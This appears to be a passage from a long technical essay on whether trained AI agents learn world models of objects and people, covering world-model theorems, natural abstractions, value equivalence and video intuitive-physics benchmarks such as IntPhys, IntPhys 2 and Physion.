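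The first assumption is full observation, under which no ball is ever hidden from the agent. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and allows random choices, but only for goals defined by the true state of the world. Cifuentes acknowledges that, in the proof, the agent can do no better after its first move than wander at random, and it may reach the goal without knowing. If the goals are instead defined by what the agent sees, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes adds that the result might also be false if the agent is penalized for taking time, as the Animal-AI agent is. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a more modest conclusion that suits simulation better. If episodes restart,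 an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its own observations.

The argument also requires the agent to be competent on every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper. They therefore certify the agent's world model one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. An agent could pass this test on every transition involving balls and still have a useless model of bystanders.

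Finally, the theorem takes the list of states as given. It recovers a table of probabilities for moving from, say, state 14 to state 9. A ball might exist in that table only as a regularity across thousands of entries, with no part of the agent representing it. Richens and colleagues also note that if each state has two parts, almost any table is consistent with the first part causing the second and with the reverse. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent needs the causal structure when it must adapt to changes in the world itself. The theorem also requires that the agent be able to get from any state to any other, so it excludes worlds in which a vase breaks for good or a person dies, unless a restart undoes the damage.

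### Whether different learners converge

An agent could describe the same table of transitions internally in many ways, and people need its description to contain something like theirs. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that it usually will. The hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has two parts. The first is that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people use. A ball has an enormous number of atoms, but from across the room only its position, speed, size and colour make much difference. The second is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

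Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that supports the second part under strict conditions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two portions of what both learners observe, for instance the video before and after a ball rolls behind a wall. A latent variable *Λ* in one learner's model is natural if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*), so that once *Λ* is known, one portion gives no further help in predicting the other
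- redundancy: *H*(*Λ* | *X*₁) ≤ *ε* and *H*(*Λ* | *X*₂) ≤ *ε*, so that either portion alone is enough to work out *Λ*, up to a small uncertainty *ε* measured in bits

If *Λ* is natural, the other learner's latent variables determine it, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee.

The ball fits well because either clip shows its size and colour and, if it rolls steadily, is enough to work out its path. Once these are known, the first clip gives no further information about the second. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general version of this case, in which part of a system's state stays constant over a long period while the rest gets scrambled, and the constant part is approximately natural. A creature's goal may also qualify if the creature heads for the same food before and after it passes behind the wall. Pain that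 a person conceals does not qualify, because neither clip reveals it.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because raw pixels count as a latent variable under these conditions. A learner that only stores the first clip therefore satisfies them. The ball's colour can be computed from the stored pixels, but the learner has no separate variable for the colour or the ball. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a related distinction between *useful* abstractions, of which there may be many, and *unique* ones. People and machines would be likely to share the same set only if the abstractions were unique.

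The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that convergence is common in practice: children learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But most of those networks learned from photographs and text produced by people, whereas an agent that learns from reward in a simulator may never have to make the same predictions as people.

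### What reward lets a model leave out

The clearest account of what such an agent can ignore comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent often evaluates a policy π by repeatedly applying a formula called the Bellman operator to a function *v*, which gives each state a score:

𝒯π[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γ* *v*(*S*′)]

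Here *A* is the action that π chooses in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state and *γ* is now a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A model may therefore merge two states if they lead to the same future reward under those policies and functions.

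*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this further, so that a model only has to get the long-run value of each policy right. If a state has two components, *x* and *y*, and the value of every policy under consideration depends only on *x*, then the model can assign *y* any behaviour.

An agent is in a room with an exit worth 10 points and a bystander in the way. It can walk straight to the exit in one step, knocking the bystander down, or take a two-step detour. With *γ* = 0.9, going straight is worth 10 points and the detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, whether the bystander is standing or already on the floor. The true model has separate states for "standing" and "fallen" at each of the agent's positions. A model with only the positions gives the same two values, so the agent chooses the same plan and earns the same reward. The same is true of a model that wrongly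 predicts what happens to the bystander when touched, as long as it correctly predicts that the agent can pass.

In a second task, the exit is locked, and only a standing bystander will open it. In half the episodes, the bystander is already on the floor when the agent arrives. A more distant exit is worth 5 points after discounting. The best policy takes the detour for 9 points when the bystander is standing and uses the distant exit for 5 points otherwise, averaging 7. An agent that treats the two cases alike values the detour at half of 9, or 4.5, so it always uses the distant exit and earns 5. Telling a standing bystander from a fallen one is now worth an average of 2 points per episode.

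In the new task, the agent also has a reason not to knock the bystander down, because nobody would then open the exit. It would have the same reason not to snap a key in a lock. Its model needs one more bit of information, which could equally describe the state of a lever.

Adding tasks does constrain the model. If the rewards are known and the world has |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, Grimm and colleagues show that the set of permissible transition tables has dimension at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*), where *m* counts independent policies and *k* counts independent functions. The room has two actions and six states, since there are three positions and the bystander is either standing or fallen. The bound reaches zero, leaving only the true table, when *m* = 2 and *k* = 6. Functions that depend on position alone can supply at most three of the six independent functions.

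Limited memory favours representing a lasting ball over storing a list of histories, but it also favours leaving out the bystander. In experiments on three simple tasks, including a game of catch, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models were small. They also show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, reduces an upper limit on how far its model departs from value equivalence.

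Much therefore depends on what the agent has to predict besides reward. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) distinguishes summaries of the past that predict future reward, summaries that also predict the agent's own next summary, and summaries that predict the next observation, as a belief state does. Ordinary training by reward requires only the first kind. A world model that has to predict future images must include the bystander's fall because the fall is visible, whether or not it affects reward.

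### One behaviour, several ontologies

Even if training preserves every difference between states, it is still unclear what things those differences are between. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem for translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's history. Pointing cannot settle which one it means, because whenever one of these is present, the others are too.

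Quine later generalised the argument using what he called proxy functions. A proxy function *f* pairs each thing with exactly one other thing, for instance Harry with the universe minus Harry. If every name that referred to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and every predicate that was true of *x* is now true of *f*(*x*), the same sentences come out true and speakers have no reason to say anything different.

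The memory of the agent in the cup game is ambiguous in the same way. A single memory state could mean "the ball is at place 1", "places 2 and 3 are empty" or "choosing the cup at place 1 brings a reward". All three readings fit everything the agent does, with or without a blackout. The game therefore cannot show whether the agent represents a lasting ball or a reward that moves with a cup, which are very different ontologies.

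Quine concluded that there is no fact about what a word refers to. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, identifies the extra premise this requires, that only the outward use of language determines reference. Philosophers have resisted this premise. David Lewis held that some candidates, such as rabbits, are better suited to be referents because they are more natural (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). With a neural network, researchers can also inspect internal activity as well as outward behaviour. Even so, an activity pattern that tracks a ball tracks the universe minus the ball equally well.

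This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless for designers. If *f* is one-to-one, they can score the agent's states by *U*′(*f*(*x*)) = *U*(*x*), and every plan's score stays the same. An agent that guards "the universe minus Anna", with "harm" reinterpreted to match, still guards Anna. The harm comes from representing different things by the same state, as the warehouse agent did with crates and people.

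The ambiguity between people and orange vests in that warehouse is more ordinary than Quine's puzzle, and also dangerous. Unlike Quine's puzzle, it would be settled by a further test, if someone thought to run one.

### What the theory predicts

The results fit together once the range of tasks is specified. For a capable agent with limited memory, they suggest that training demands roughly the following:

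| What training demands | What the agent must represent about a hidden ball | What it must represent about a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| One task, in which hidden things stay put | The place where it last saw the ball | At most an obstacle |
| Tasks in which things move while hidden | A position that it updates over time | At most a moving obstacle |
| Many tasks, some of which depend on the bystander | The position, and any property that affects reward | Whatever affects reward, such as being on their feet or heading for the exit |
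| Prediction of future images as well | What the ball will look like when it reappears | Visible behaviour, including behaviour that never affects reward |

Objects are strong candidates on this account, because almost any varied set of physical tasks will involve things that move while out of sight, and one compact variable for a ball's position is useful in all of them. The goals of other agents are the next strongest, because they help with prediction wherever those agents hinder or help. But the theory requires only that the information be present, and a network could spread it across many units that no one would recognise as a ball or a goal.

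Persons are different because no row of the table requires the agent to represent an experience that affects neither its reward nor what it sees. Adding tasks in which injuries lower the agent's score would make it track the signs of injury that affect the score. This might produce a good concept of a person if the tasks were varied enough and the concept were the most efficient way to handle them all, but none of these theorems shows that it would.

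The predictions concern the minimum a network must learn, and a trained network may learn more or less than that. Value equivalence allows a model to leave out the bystander but does not require it to, so a network may still learn about people if doing so is easy. Training may also end before the network reaches the competence that the theorems assume, and some networks that play games well have weak models of the game.

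## Surprise tests on video: IntPhys and its successors

In theory, a model trained to predict future images must keep track of a ball hidden behind a wall, because otherwise it can't predict what appears when the wall comes down. Researchers test this with the violation-of-expectation method from infant studies, using a model's prediction error as the measure of its surprise. Most of the models learned from recorded video and have never chosen an action, so they only loosely resemble an agent trained in simulation. LeWorldModel is more similar to such an agent because it learned from simulated control tasks.

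### The IntPhys clips

Riochet and colleagues made the IntPhys clips with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. The clips come in three blocks. The impossible clips show objects popping into or out of existence in the object permanence block, a rigid object changing shape in the shape constancy block, and an object jumping from one place to another in the continuity block.

Each block has 18 scenarios, which combine three factors. The violation happens in plain view or behind a screen, the scene has one, two or three objects, and the objects stand still, pass one screen or pass two. With two screens, the two violations cancel out. For example, an object might vanish behind the first screen and reappear after the second, so a viewer who only counts objects at the start and the end notices nothing. The test set has 200 versions of each scenario, with random shapes, textures, paths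 and camera positions, which makes 3,600 clips per block. Riochet and colleagues supply 15,000 training clips, all physically possible.

The clips come in matched sets of four. For example, a screen rises in front of either one ball or two, hides everything behind it, and drops again to reveal either one ball or two. The two beginnings and two endings combine to make four clips. Those that go from one ball to one (1→1) or from two to two (2→2) are possible, while 1→2 and 2→1 are not. Together, the two possible clips contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, so a single frame is never enough to tell whether a clip is possible.

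### Scoring a matched set by hand

At each moment *t*, the model gets the last few frames and predicts a list of numbers, *ẑ*ₜ, that describes the frames to come. These numbers can be pixels or more abstract features. The surprise score is the distance between the prediction and the numbers *z*ₜ computed from the frames that actually follow:

*S*ₜ = ‖*ẑ*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖₁ = Σᵢ |*ẑ*ₜ,ᵢ − *z*ₜ,ᵢ|

A whole clip's score is usually the average of *S*ₜ, and sometimes its highest value.

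A made-up example has only two features, the number of balls in view and the height of the screen from 0 to 1. The clip starts with one ball. As the screen rises, the model predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the actual values in the next frame are (0.4, 0.7), so the surprise is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. With the screen up, it predicts (0, 0.9) and the actual values are (0, 1), so the surprise is 0.1. When the screen is down again, a model that has kept track of the ball predicts (0.9, 0.1). In the possible clip, the actual values are (1, 0), so the surprise is 0.2 and the clip's average is 0.6/3 = 0.20. In the impossible clip, there are two balls and the values are (2, 0), so the surprise is 1.2 and the average is 1.6/3 = 0.53. The model gets the pair right because its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip.

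A model that forgets whatever it can't see would predict (0, 0.1) for that last moment. It also gets this pair right, because two balls is further from zero than one, but it gets the other half of the set wrong. The table assumes that the first two moments contribute 0.4 in every clip, and that the model with memory predicts (1.9, 0.1) after seeing two balls.

| Clip | Average surprise, model that tracks the balls | Average surprise, model that forgets them |
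|---|---|---|
| 1→1 (possible) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1→2 (impossible) | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 2→2 (possible) | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 2→1 (impossible) | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The forgetful model assigns more surprise to 2→2 than to 2→1, so it gets one pair right and one wrong. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the model carries nothing across the gap, each beginning adds a fixed amount to a clip's total surprise (*b*₁ or *b*₂), and so does each ending (*e*₁ or *e*₂). The possible clips add up to (*b*₁ + *e*₁) + (*b*₂ + *e*₂) and the impossible ones to (*b*₁ + *e*₂) + (*b*₂ + *e*₁), which is the same sum. On properly matched clips, average surprise therefore can't beat chance on a hidden violation unless the model retains something about the beginning until the end.

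Riochet and colleagues report two error rates, and random guessing gives 50% on both. The relative error is the share of matched sets in which the possible clips get a lower total plausibility score than the impossible ones. The absolute error pools clips from all the sets. It is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible clip is rated more plausible than a randomly chosen possible one, which equals one minus the area under the ROC curve. A low absolute error is harder to achieve, since a crowded but physically possible scene may be harder to predict than a simple scene in which a cube vanishes.

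Both rest on the assumption, stated in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), that if a model's predictions capture real physics, its surprise will be lower for possible videos than for impossible ones.

### The first baselines and the human comparison

The original baselines were two small neural networks trained on the possible clips. Early versions that predicted pixels failed to produce convincing motion, especially for small objects, so Riochet and colleagues had the networks predict masks instead, which label each part of the picture as background, screen or object. The labels came from the simulator, so the networks did not have to learn the category "object" without labels.

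Even with that help, the models failed whenever a screen hid the violation. The better of the two, predicting a third of a second ahead, had a relative error of 9% on object permanence when the violation was visible and 49% when it was hidden. The rates were 16% and 49% on shape constancy, and 28% and 49% on continuity. The forgetful model in the table behaves the same way. Predicting more than two seconds ahead, which is longer than some objects stayed hidden, did not help in the hidden cases, where the error was 51% or 52% in all three blocks.

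People also made many errors. Riochet and colleagues recruited 540 online participants, told them that some clips showed things that could not happen, and had each person rate 40 clips from 1 (most implausible) to 6. On object permanence, error rose from 18% when the violation was visible to 30% when it was hidden. It rose from 22% to 30% on shape constancy and from 28% to 47% on continuity. When the objects were moving and the jump happened behind a screen, people were at chance. Matching human performance on the hidden continuity clips is therefore no achievement. The participants were paid a dollar for about seven minutes, and many of them were probably not concentrating very hard.

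### V-JEPA and prediction in feature space

The result that changed the picture came from Meta. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.)

Training uses clips of up to three seconds, cut into small patches. The procedure hides large blocks of the picture, and an encoder turns the rest into features. A second network, the predictor, predicts the features of the hidden blocks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the correct features from the whole clip, and training reduces the difference between the two. Because the target is learned features and not the picture, the system can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves on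 a tree. For the surprise test, the researchers hide the future frames instead.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs without training on any of the benchmark's clips. It scored 66% on GRASP, which also uses simulated clips, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. The comparison models did little better than untrained networks. One was VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing blocks as V-JEPA does but predicts their pixels. The others were Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now-dated language models that accept video. Because the language models have no prediction error to measure, the researchers asked them which of two videos broke the laws of physics. In 10–15% of cases Gemini didn't choose, for instance answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted that as a mistake.

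Garrido and colleagues also trained a smaller version of V-JEPA five times on instructional videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks on individual physical properties. On IntPhys, it scored 84–86% in each block, against 51–52% for the untrained networks. On GRASP, it outperformed them on object permanence, continuity, support, gravity and inertia, but not significantly on colour constancy, solidity or collision. Solidity and contact are two of Spelke's principles for what makes something an object. V-JEPA seems to have learned that objects persist, but not much about how they interact.

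Baillargeon, who worked on the drawbridge experiments, helped to build InfLevel, and like those experiments it relies on what the viewer saw earlier. For two of its three properties, gravity and solidity, an opening sequence shows the container that will be used, such as a cup that may or may not have a bottom. The main event hides any alteration, so a viewer who missed the opening can't tell whether a ball should fall through. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time and could not retain the opening. It scored 72% on the remaining property, object permanence, against 52.5% for untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the clips as if every container were intact. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, probably because a ball that falls through a cup then bounces around on the table, which is harder to predict with or without an understanding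 of containers.

### How much video it takes

Garrido and colleagues varied the training and found that the type of footage mattered more than the amount. A network trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored almost at chance. One trained on videos of people's activities did better, and instructional videos worked best. A network trained on only 128 hours of instructional video, a thousandth of the full set, still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. A network with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, scored over 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by only about five points.

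They argue from this that children need not be born with knowledge of objects, since a general learning method can acquire it. The network had only 128 hours of footage, but it went through the equivalent of 30 years of video, seeing each hour about 2,000 times. The footage was also filmed by adults, who point cameras at things and keep them in frame. An agent that starts out by bumping into the walls of a simulated arena gets much worse video to learn from.

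### Pairs and single clips

The 98% score comes from comparing paired videos of the same event, one with a violation and one without. An agent in the world has to notice that something is wrong from a single viewing, and the absolute error measures this ability. The table gives the absolute error for the long-range baseline, for people, and for two sizes of V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues ran on the full test set. Each cell lists the error for visible violations first, then for hidden ones.

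| | Object permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | 37% / 50% | 43% / 50% | 46% / 50% |
| V-JEPA, smaller | 26% / 48% | 30% / 48% | 26% / 49% |
| V-JEPA, larger | 8% / 28% | 12% / 30% | 8% / 44% |
| People | 18% / 30% | 22% / 30% | 28% / 47% |

On single clips with a hidden violation, the smaller V-JEPA is close to guessing, although its error on matched pairs for hidden object permanence is only 1.8%. This is probably because the effect is so small. In a set of 60 object permanence pairs, the impossible clip's average surprise was about 0.008 higher than its partner's, on a base of 0.56. Possible clips varied among themselves by twice that much (a standard deviation of 0.016), so the effect is visible only when the clips being compared are otherwise the same. It is easier to detect using the highest surprise in a clip instead of the average, and the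 V-JEPA figures in the table are based on the highest.

For each property, the researchers also picked the number of past frames that gave V-JEPA its best score. They disclose this and show that using a fixed number lowers the score only slightly.

*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* reports a more worrying result from transformed clips. Flipping a video left to right breaks no law of physics, while turning it upside down or running it backwards often does. V-JEPA's surprise followed this pattern on GRASP clips. On IntPhys clips, however, its surprise rose for the left–right flips and not for the others, which should not happen in a model that had learned gravity from watching the world.

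### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, after the first was nearly solved. It tests four principles: permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. The scenes are close to photorealistic, with moving shadows. Every violation involves something going out of view, often because the camera turns away and back, and things stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests.

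The sets of four work slightly differently for solidity. A silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, then either changes course or carries straight on. The same outcome, carrying straight on, is possible without the brick but impossible with it.

There are 1,416 clips, of which 1,012 form the main set. The answers to another 344 are secret, so researchers can only score a model on them by submitting its answers to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. Three people judged each clip, and their majority vote was right 96% of the time on the main set and 92% on the secret set.

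| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos 4B | Compressed images | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | Text | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

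The models' scores on the main set are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and kept the best run. The prediction-based models also had an easier task because they compared the two clips in a pair, while the people and the language models judged one clip at a time.

Two results in the table don't fit Garrido and colleagues' account. Cosmos, which learned to generate video and which Bordes and colleagues class with the pixel predictors, scored 85% on the original IntPhys, so predicting in an abstract feature space can't be the only route to a good score on that test. V-JEPA 2 did worse on the same test than its predecessor, despite being trained on far more video.

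The drop from 98% to 54% might come from the moving cameras, the realistic scenery or the longer gaps. The moving cameras don't seem to be the main cause, since both V-JEPA models scored somewhat better on the moving-camera clips than on the fixed ones. Bordes and colleagues lean towards limited memory as the explanation. If so, the low score is better evidence of how long V-JEPA can retain information than of whether it represents objects, and designers can give an agent a longer memory.

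The language models' verdicts also often changed between renderings of the same event. Part of the benchmark contains three such renderings, which look identical to a person but differ in tiny ways, such as the drift of the clouds. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *PhysMRV* that such models also fail because nearly all the video they learned from shows possible events, so they lean towards calling any event plausible. As of July 2026, the paper still puts video-language models well below people on tests of this kind.

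### The current best score

The highest score so far on IntPhys 2 appears to be 93.3%, which Internò, Pondaven and colleagues reported in *GEOPHYS* in June 2026. The networks that achieved it were not trained on any video.

The method feeds a clip one frame at a time to four existing networks that process still images. Each network turns each frame into a list of features *z*ₜ, so the clip becomes a path through the space of possible lists. The method then measures how irregular the path is. One measure is the standard deviation of the step length ‖*z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ‖ over the clip. Others are based on how sharply the path turns and how abruptly it accelerates. The method classifies the clip with the more irregular path in each pair as impossible. Nothing is trained on physics, although the researchers used labelled pairs from a different benchmark to choose which layer of each network to read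 and which measure to use.

These networks process each frame separately and have no memory. They probably avoid the cancellation that defeats a forgetful model because it applies to averages, whereas this measure is a standard deviation. The measure itself compares the beginning of the clip with the end, so the network doesn't have to. Suppose the features change by 1 per frame when one ball is rolling and by 2 when two are. The step length is constant throughout 1→1 and throughout 2→2, so its standard deviation is 0. In 1→2 and 2→1, the step length is 1 for half the clip and 2 for the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

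That explanation can't be complete. One of the four networks was scored by average acceleration, which adds up changes between neighbouring frames and should therefore cancel on perfectly matched clips. Yet that network, like the other three, beat all earlier models on its own. This suggests that some of the impossible clips in IntPhys 2 can be detected from moment-to-moment changes alone, without any memory.

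Internò and colleagues call the link between irregular paths and impossible events "purely statistical" and do not argue that the networks represent physics. Their comparison with brain recordings supports this caution. The recordings came from 16 people who watched one object go behind a screen and two come out, and the comparison used a signal that rises with the number of objects a person is holding in visual memory. That signal stayed up while the object was hidden, but the signal from the image network fell to nearly zero and rose again only when the objects reappeared.

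Other methods have scored much lower. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of several video generators and encoders. These classifiers judged single IntPhys 2 clips correctly only about 55–68% of the time. The 93.3% is a score on pairs, so it isn't comparable with that result or with the human figure. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also points out that a benchmark score alone doesn't distinguish sensitivity to physics from a general sensitivity to how videos unfold.

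### Looking at where the surprise occurs

A model can get the right whole-clip score without detecting the violation. If a ball vanishes in one corner, the average error can be higher for the impossible clip only because the model's errors differ in the opposite corner. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) checks for this by marking the patches of the picture, and the moments, in which evidence of the violation is visible. It then subtracts the possible clip's prediction error from the impossible clip's, once over everything and once over the marked patches only. A positive difference means the impossible clip was harder to predict, which is the correct result.

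The difference measured at the violation and the difference averaged over the whole clip can disagree in either direction. In one pair, the difference was +0.069 at the violation but −0.017 over the whole clip, so averaging hid a correct response. In another, it was −0.032 at the violation but +0.0007 over the whole clip, which the usual averaging method would count as a success.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Xu and Cai counted 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a test set built for a model called PLATO:

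| | Right over the whole clip | Wrong over the whole clip |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the violation | 47 | 24 |
| Wrong at the violation | 19 | 60 |

The verdicts from the whole-clip and local scores differ on 43 of the 150 pairs, or 28.7%. But the model was a small V-JEPA at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by infants, and it got fewer than half the pairs right on either score, with 66 on the whole-clip score and 71 on the local one. Differences between the two scores are unsurprising when a model is close to guessing. By the end of training the verdicts matched on about 89% of pairs, but they had also matched on about 89% before training began, so agreement between the scores is not a sign of understanding.

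The results for other models matter more to readers of published scores. A V-JEPA trained on a different set of infant video scored about 80% on continuity by the usual method but 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The large V-JEPA trained on general video rose from 68% to 73%, so it seems to have been responding to the right part of the picture.

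Xu and Cai also found an IntPhys pair in which, at the moment of the violation, three models had a larger error on the possible clip than on the impossible one. They suspect that ordinary motion is the cause. The exact position of a ball rolling out from behind a screen is hard to predict, while the empty floor left by a ball that has wrongly vanished is easy to predict. If they are right, the assumption behind surprise scores fails in the case that interests people most, when an object should reappear but doesn't.

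### LeWorldModel and simulated control tasks

The systems above only watch, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) applied the surprise test in *LeWorldModel* to a world model that also takes actions into account. The model learned from recordings of simulated tasks that contained images and actions but no rewards. The tasks included moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushing a block to a target in two dimensions (Push-T) and handling a cube with a robot arm (OGBench-Cube).

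An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, *z*ₜ, and a predictor estimates the next set from the current one and the action *a*ₜ. Training minimises

‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λR*, with *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Without the second term, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same description. *R* prevents this by penalising descriptions that are not spread out like a bell curve in every direction, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty.

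The model can also control the agent. Given a picture of the goal, a search procedure tries many sequences of actions and keeps the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal's description. The agent carries out the first few actions and then plans again. This worked better than the two rival world models on Push-T but worse on TwoRoom, the simplest task.

For the surprise test, Maes and colleagues altered recorded episodes so that either an object suddenly changed colour or one or more objects jumped to a random place. The jumps raised the model's surprise significantly in all three environments, but the colour changes did not. The researchers conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

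*Two Actions from One State* (November 2026) qualifies this with a retest on 100 matched events per task, in which both versions of an event had the same starting point and actions. LeWorldModel's surprise was again higher for jumps than for colour changes on every task, but the two were nearly equal on TwoRoom, where its planning was also weakest. A related model, Fork-JEPA, separated the two kinds of event much more clearly on TwoRoom.

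Ignoring colour isn't obviously an advantage, though. A block that instantly turns from red to blue is as impossible as one that teleports, and GRASP counts colour changes as violations. Whether a model should detect them depends on its purpose. An agent can push blocks without using colour, but it needs colour to fetch the green ball and leave the red one alone.

The objects in this test also jumped in plain view, which makes it comparable to the easy half of IntPhys, where the 2019 baseline already had an error of 7–9% on object permanence. The result shows that LeWorldModel predicts that objects will stay roughly where they were a moment ago unless an action moves them. Neither experiment tested whether it keeps track of a block that it can't see.

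### From surprise to action

Suppose an agent trained by reward in a simulator does very well on the IntPhys test, including on the hidden violations. If the score is an average over properly matched clips, and the errors occur where they should, then we can firmly conclude from the cancellation argument that the model retained some information about the hidden object until the screen came down. This is useful for a designer to know, because many agents may fail at this point.

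It would still be unclear what information survived, because if the ball stays put, a stored picture of the scene before the screen went up would work as well as a variable for the ball's position. Clips in which the ball moves while hidden are a harder test, because the old picture no longer shows where the ball is.

It also would not follow that the agent acts on its model's predictions. LeWorldModel uses its predictions to choose actions, so errors in the predictions lead to errors in the actions. But many other agents predict images only as a side task, and such an agent could show surprise when the ball vanished and still look for it in the wrong place.

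The simplest agents can't take the test because they turn images straight into actions and make no predictions, so there is no error to measure. Others, like MuZero, predict reward but not images, so a disappearing object could raise their error only if it affects the score.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. V-JEPA fails some tests because it can only process a few seconds of video, and Garrido and colleagues note that it predicts as a pure observer, with no information about actions. An agent that turns its head has information about that movement, which makes it much easier to infer that a vase now out of sight is still there, to its left. In IntPhys 2 the camera moves, but the model isn't given its motion, so an agent could do badly on those clips and still have no trouble keeping track of objects in its own environment.

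The tests also cover only inanimate objects. Riochet and colleagues left the movement of agents to future releases, and the four principles of IntPhys 2 concern solid objects. A model could therefore score perfectly on both tests while expecting people to move like inanimate objects.

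## Prediction and causal tests: Physion and later benchmarks

A surprise test scores a model's predictions against a whole clip, whereas in a prediction test the clip stops early and the model has to predict what happens next. In IntPhys, which is a surprise test, one ending breaks a general rule, so knowing that balls don't vanish can be enough to identify it. In a prediction test, both endings obey the laws of physics, and the answer depends on details such as whether the fourth domino is close enough to the third to be knocked over.

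A prediction test also needs a way for the model to answer. Researchers can compute surprise directly from the model's error, but a video network has no output that means "these two will touch". They usually train a probe to supply one, so the score depends on both the probe and the network. The systems in these tests watch clips, generate them or answer questions about them, and none learned to act through reward.

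### Physion's eight scenarios

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated videos of eight kinds of event: dominoes toppling, stacks standing or falling, objects colliding, containers holding things, objects dropping and bouncing, objects moving while attached to others, objects rolling or sliding, and cloth draping. Each clip contains one red object and one yellow object. Viewers see the first 1.5 seconds of a clip that lasts five to ten seconds, then predict whether the two objects will touch before everything comes to rest. Contact indicates how the event turned out, such as whether the tower fell or the bowl held the ball. Each scenario has 150 test clips, and the two objects touch in half of them.

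Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people, 100 per scenario, and gave them ten practice clips with feedback. The participants answered 71% of the test clips correctly. Every scenario included some clips that most people got wrong, often because a teetering object fell the unlikely way.

Like V-JEPA, the models that worked from images had an encoder and a predictor. A simple probe, fitted on 1,000 labelled clips per scenario, turned their features into a yes-or-no answer. SVG, a pixel-based model with no separate representation of objects, scored close to chance. Of two object-centric models, OP3 did slightly better than SVG and CSWM did clearly better. Networks first trained to classify photographs beat all three but still scored well below people.

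The state-based models received, instead of images, the position of every particle of every object directly from the simulator, and learned how the particles move. They matched people on many scenarios, and one, DPI, reached human level overall.

### Whether seeing is the bottleneck

Bear and colleagues conclude that extracting a physical representation from images is the main bottleneck. The state-based models support this, since they learn the dynamics well enough when given the state.

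But the state-based models receive the exact shape of surfaces that face away from the camera, which no viewer could see. People reach 71% without that information. The models also learned from exact recorded trajectories, so part of their lead may come from information that even perfect vision would not supply.

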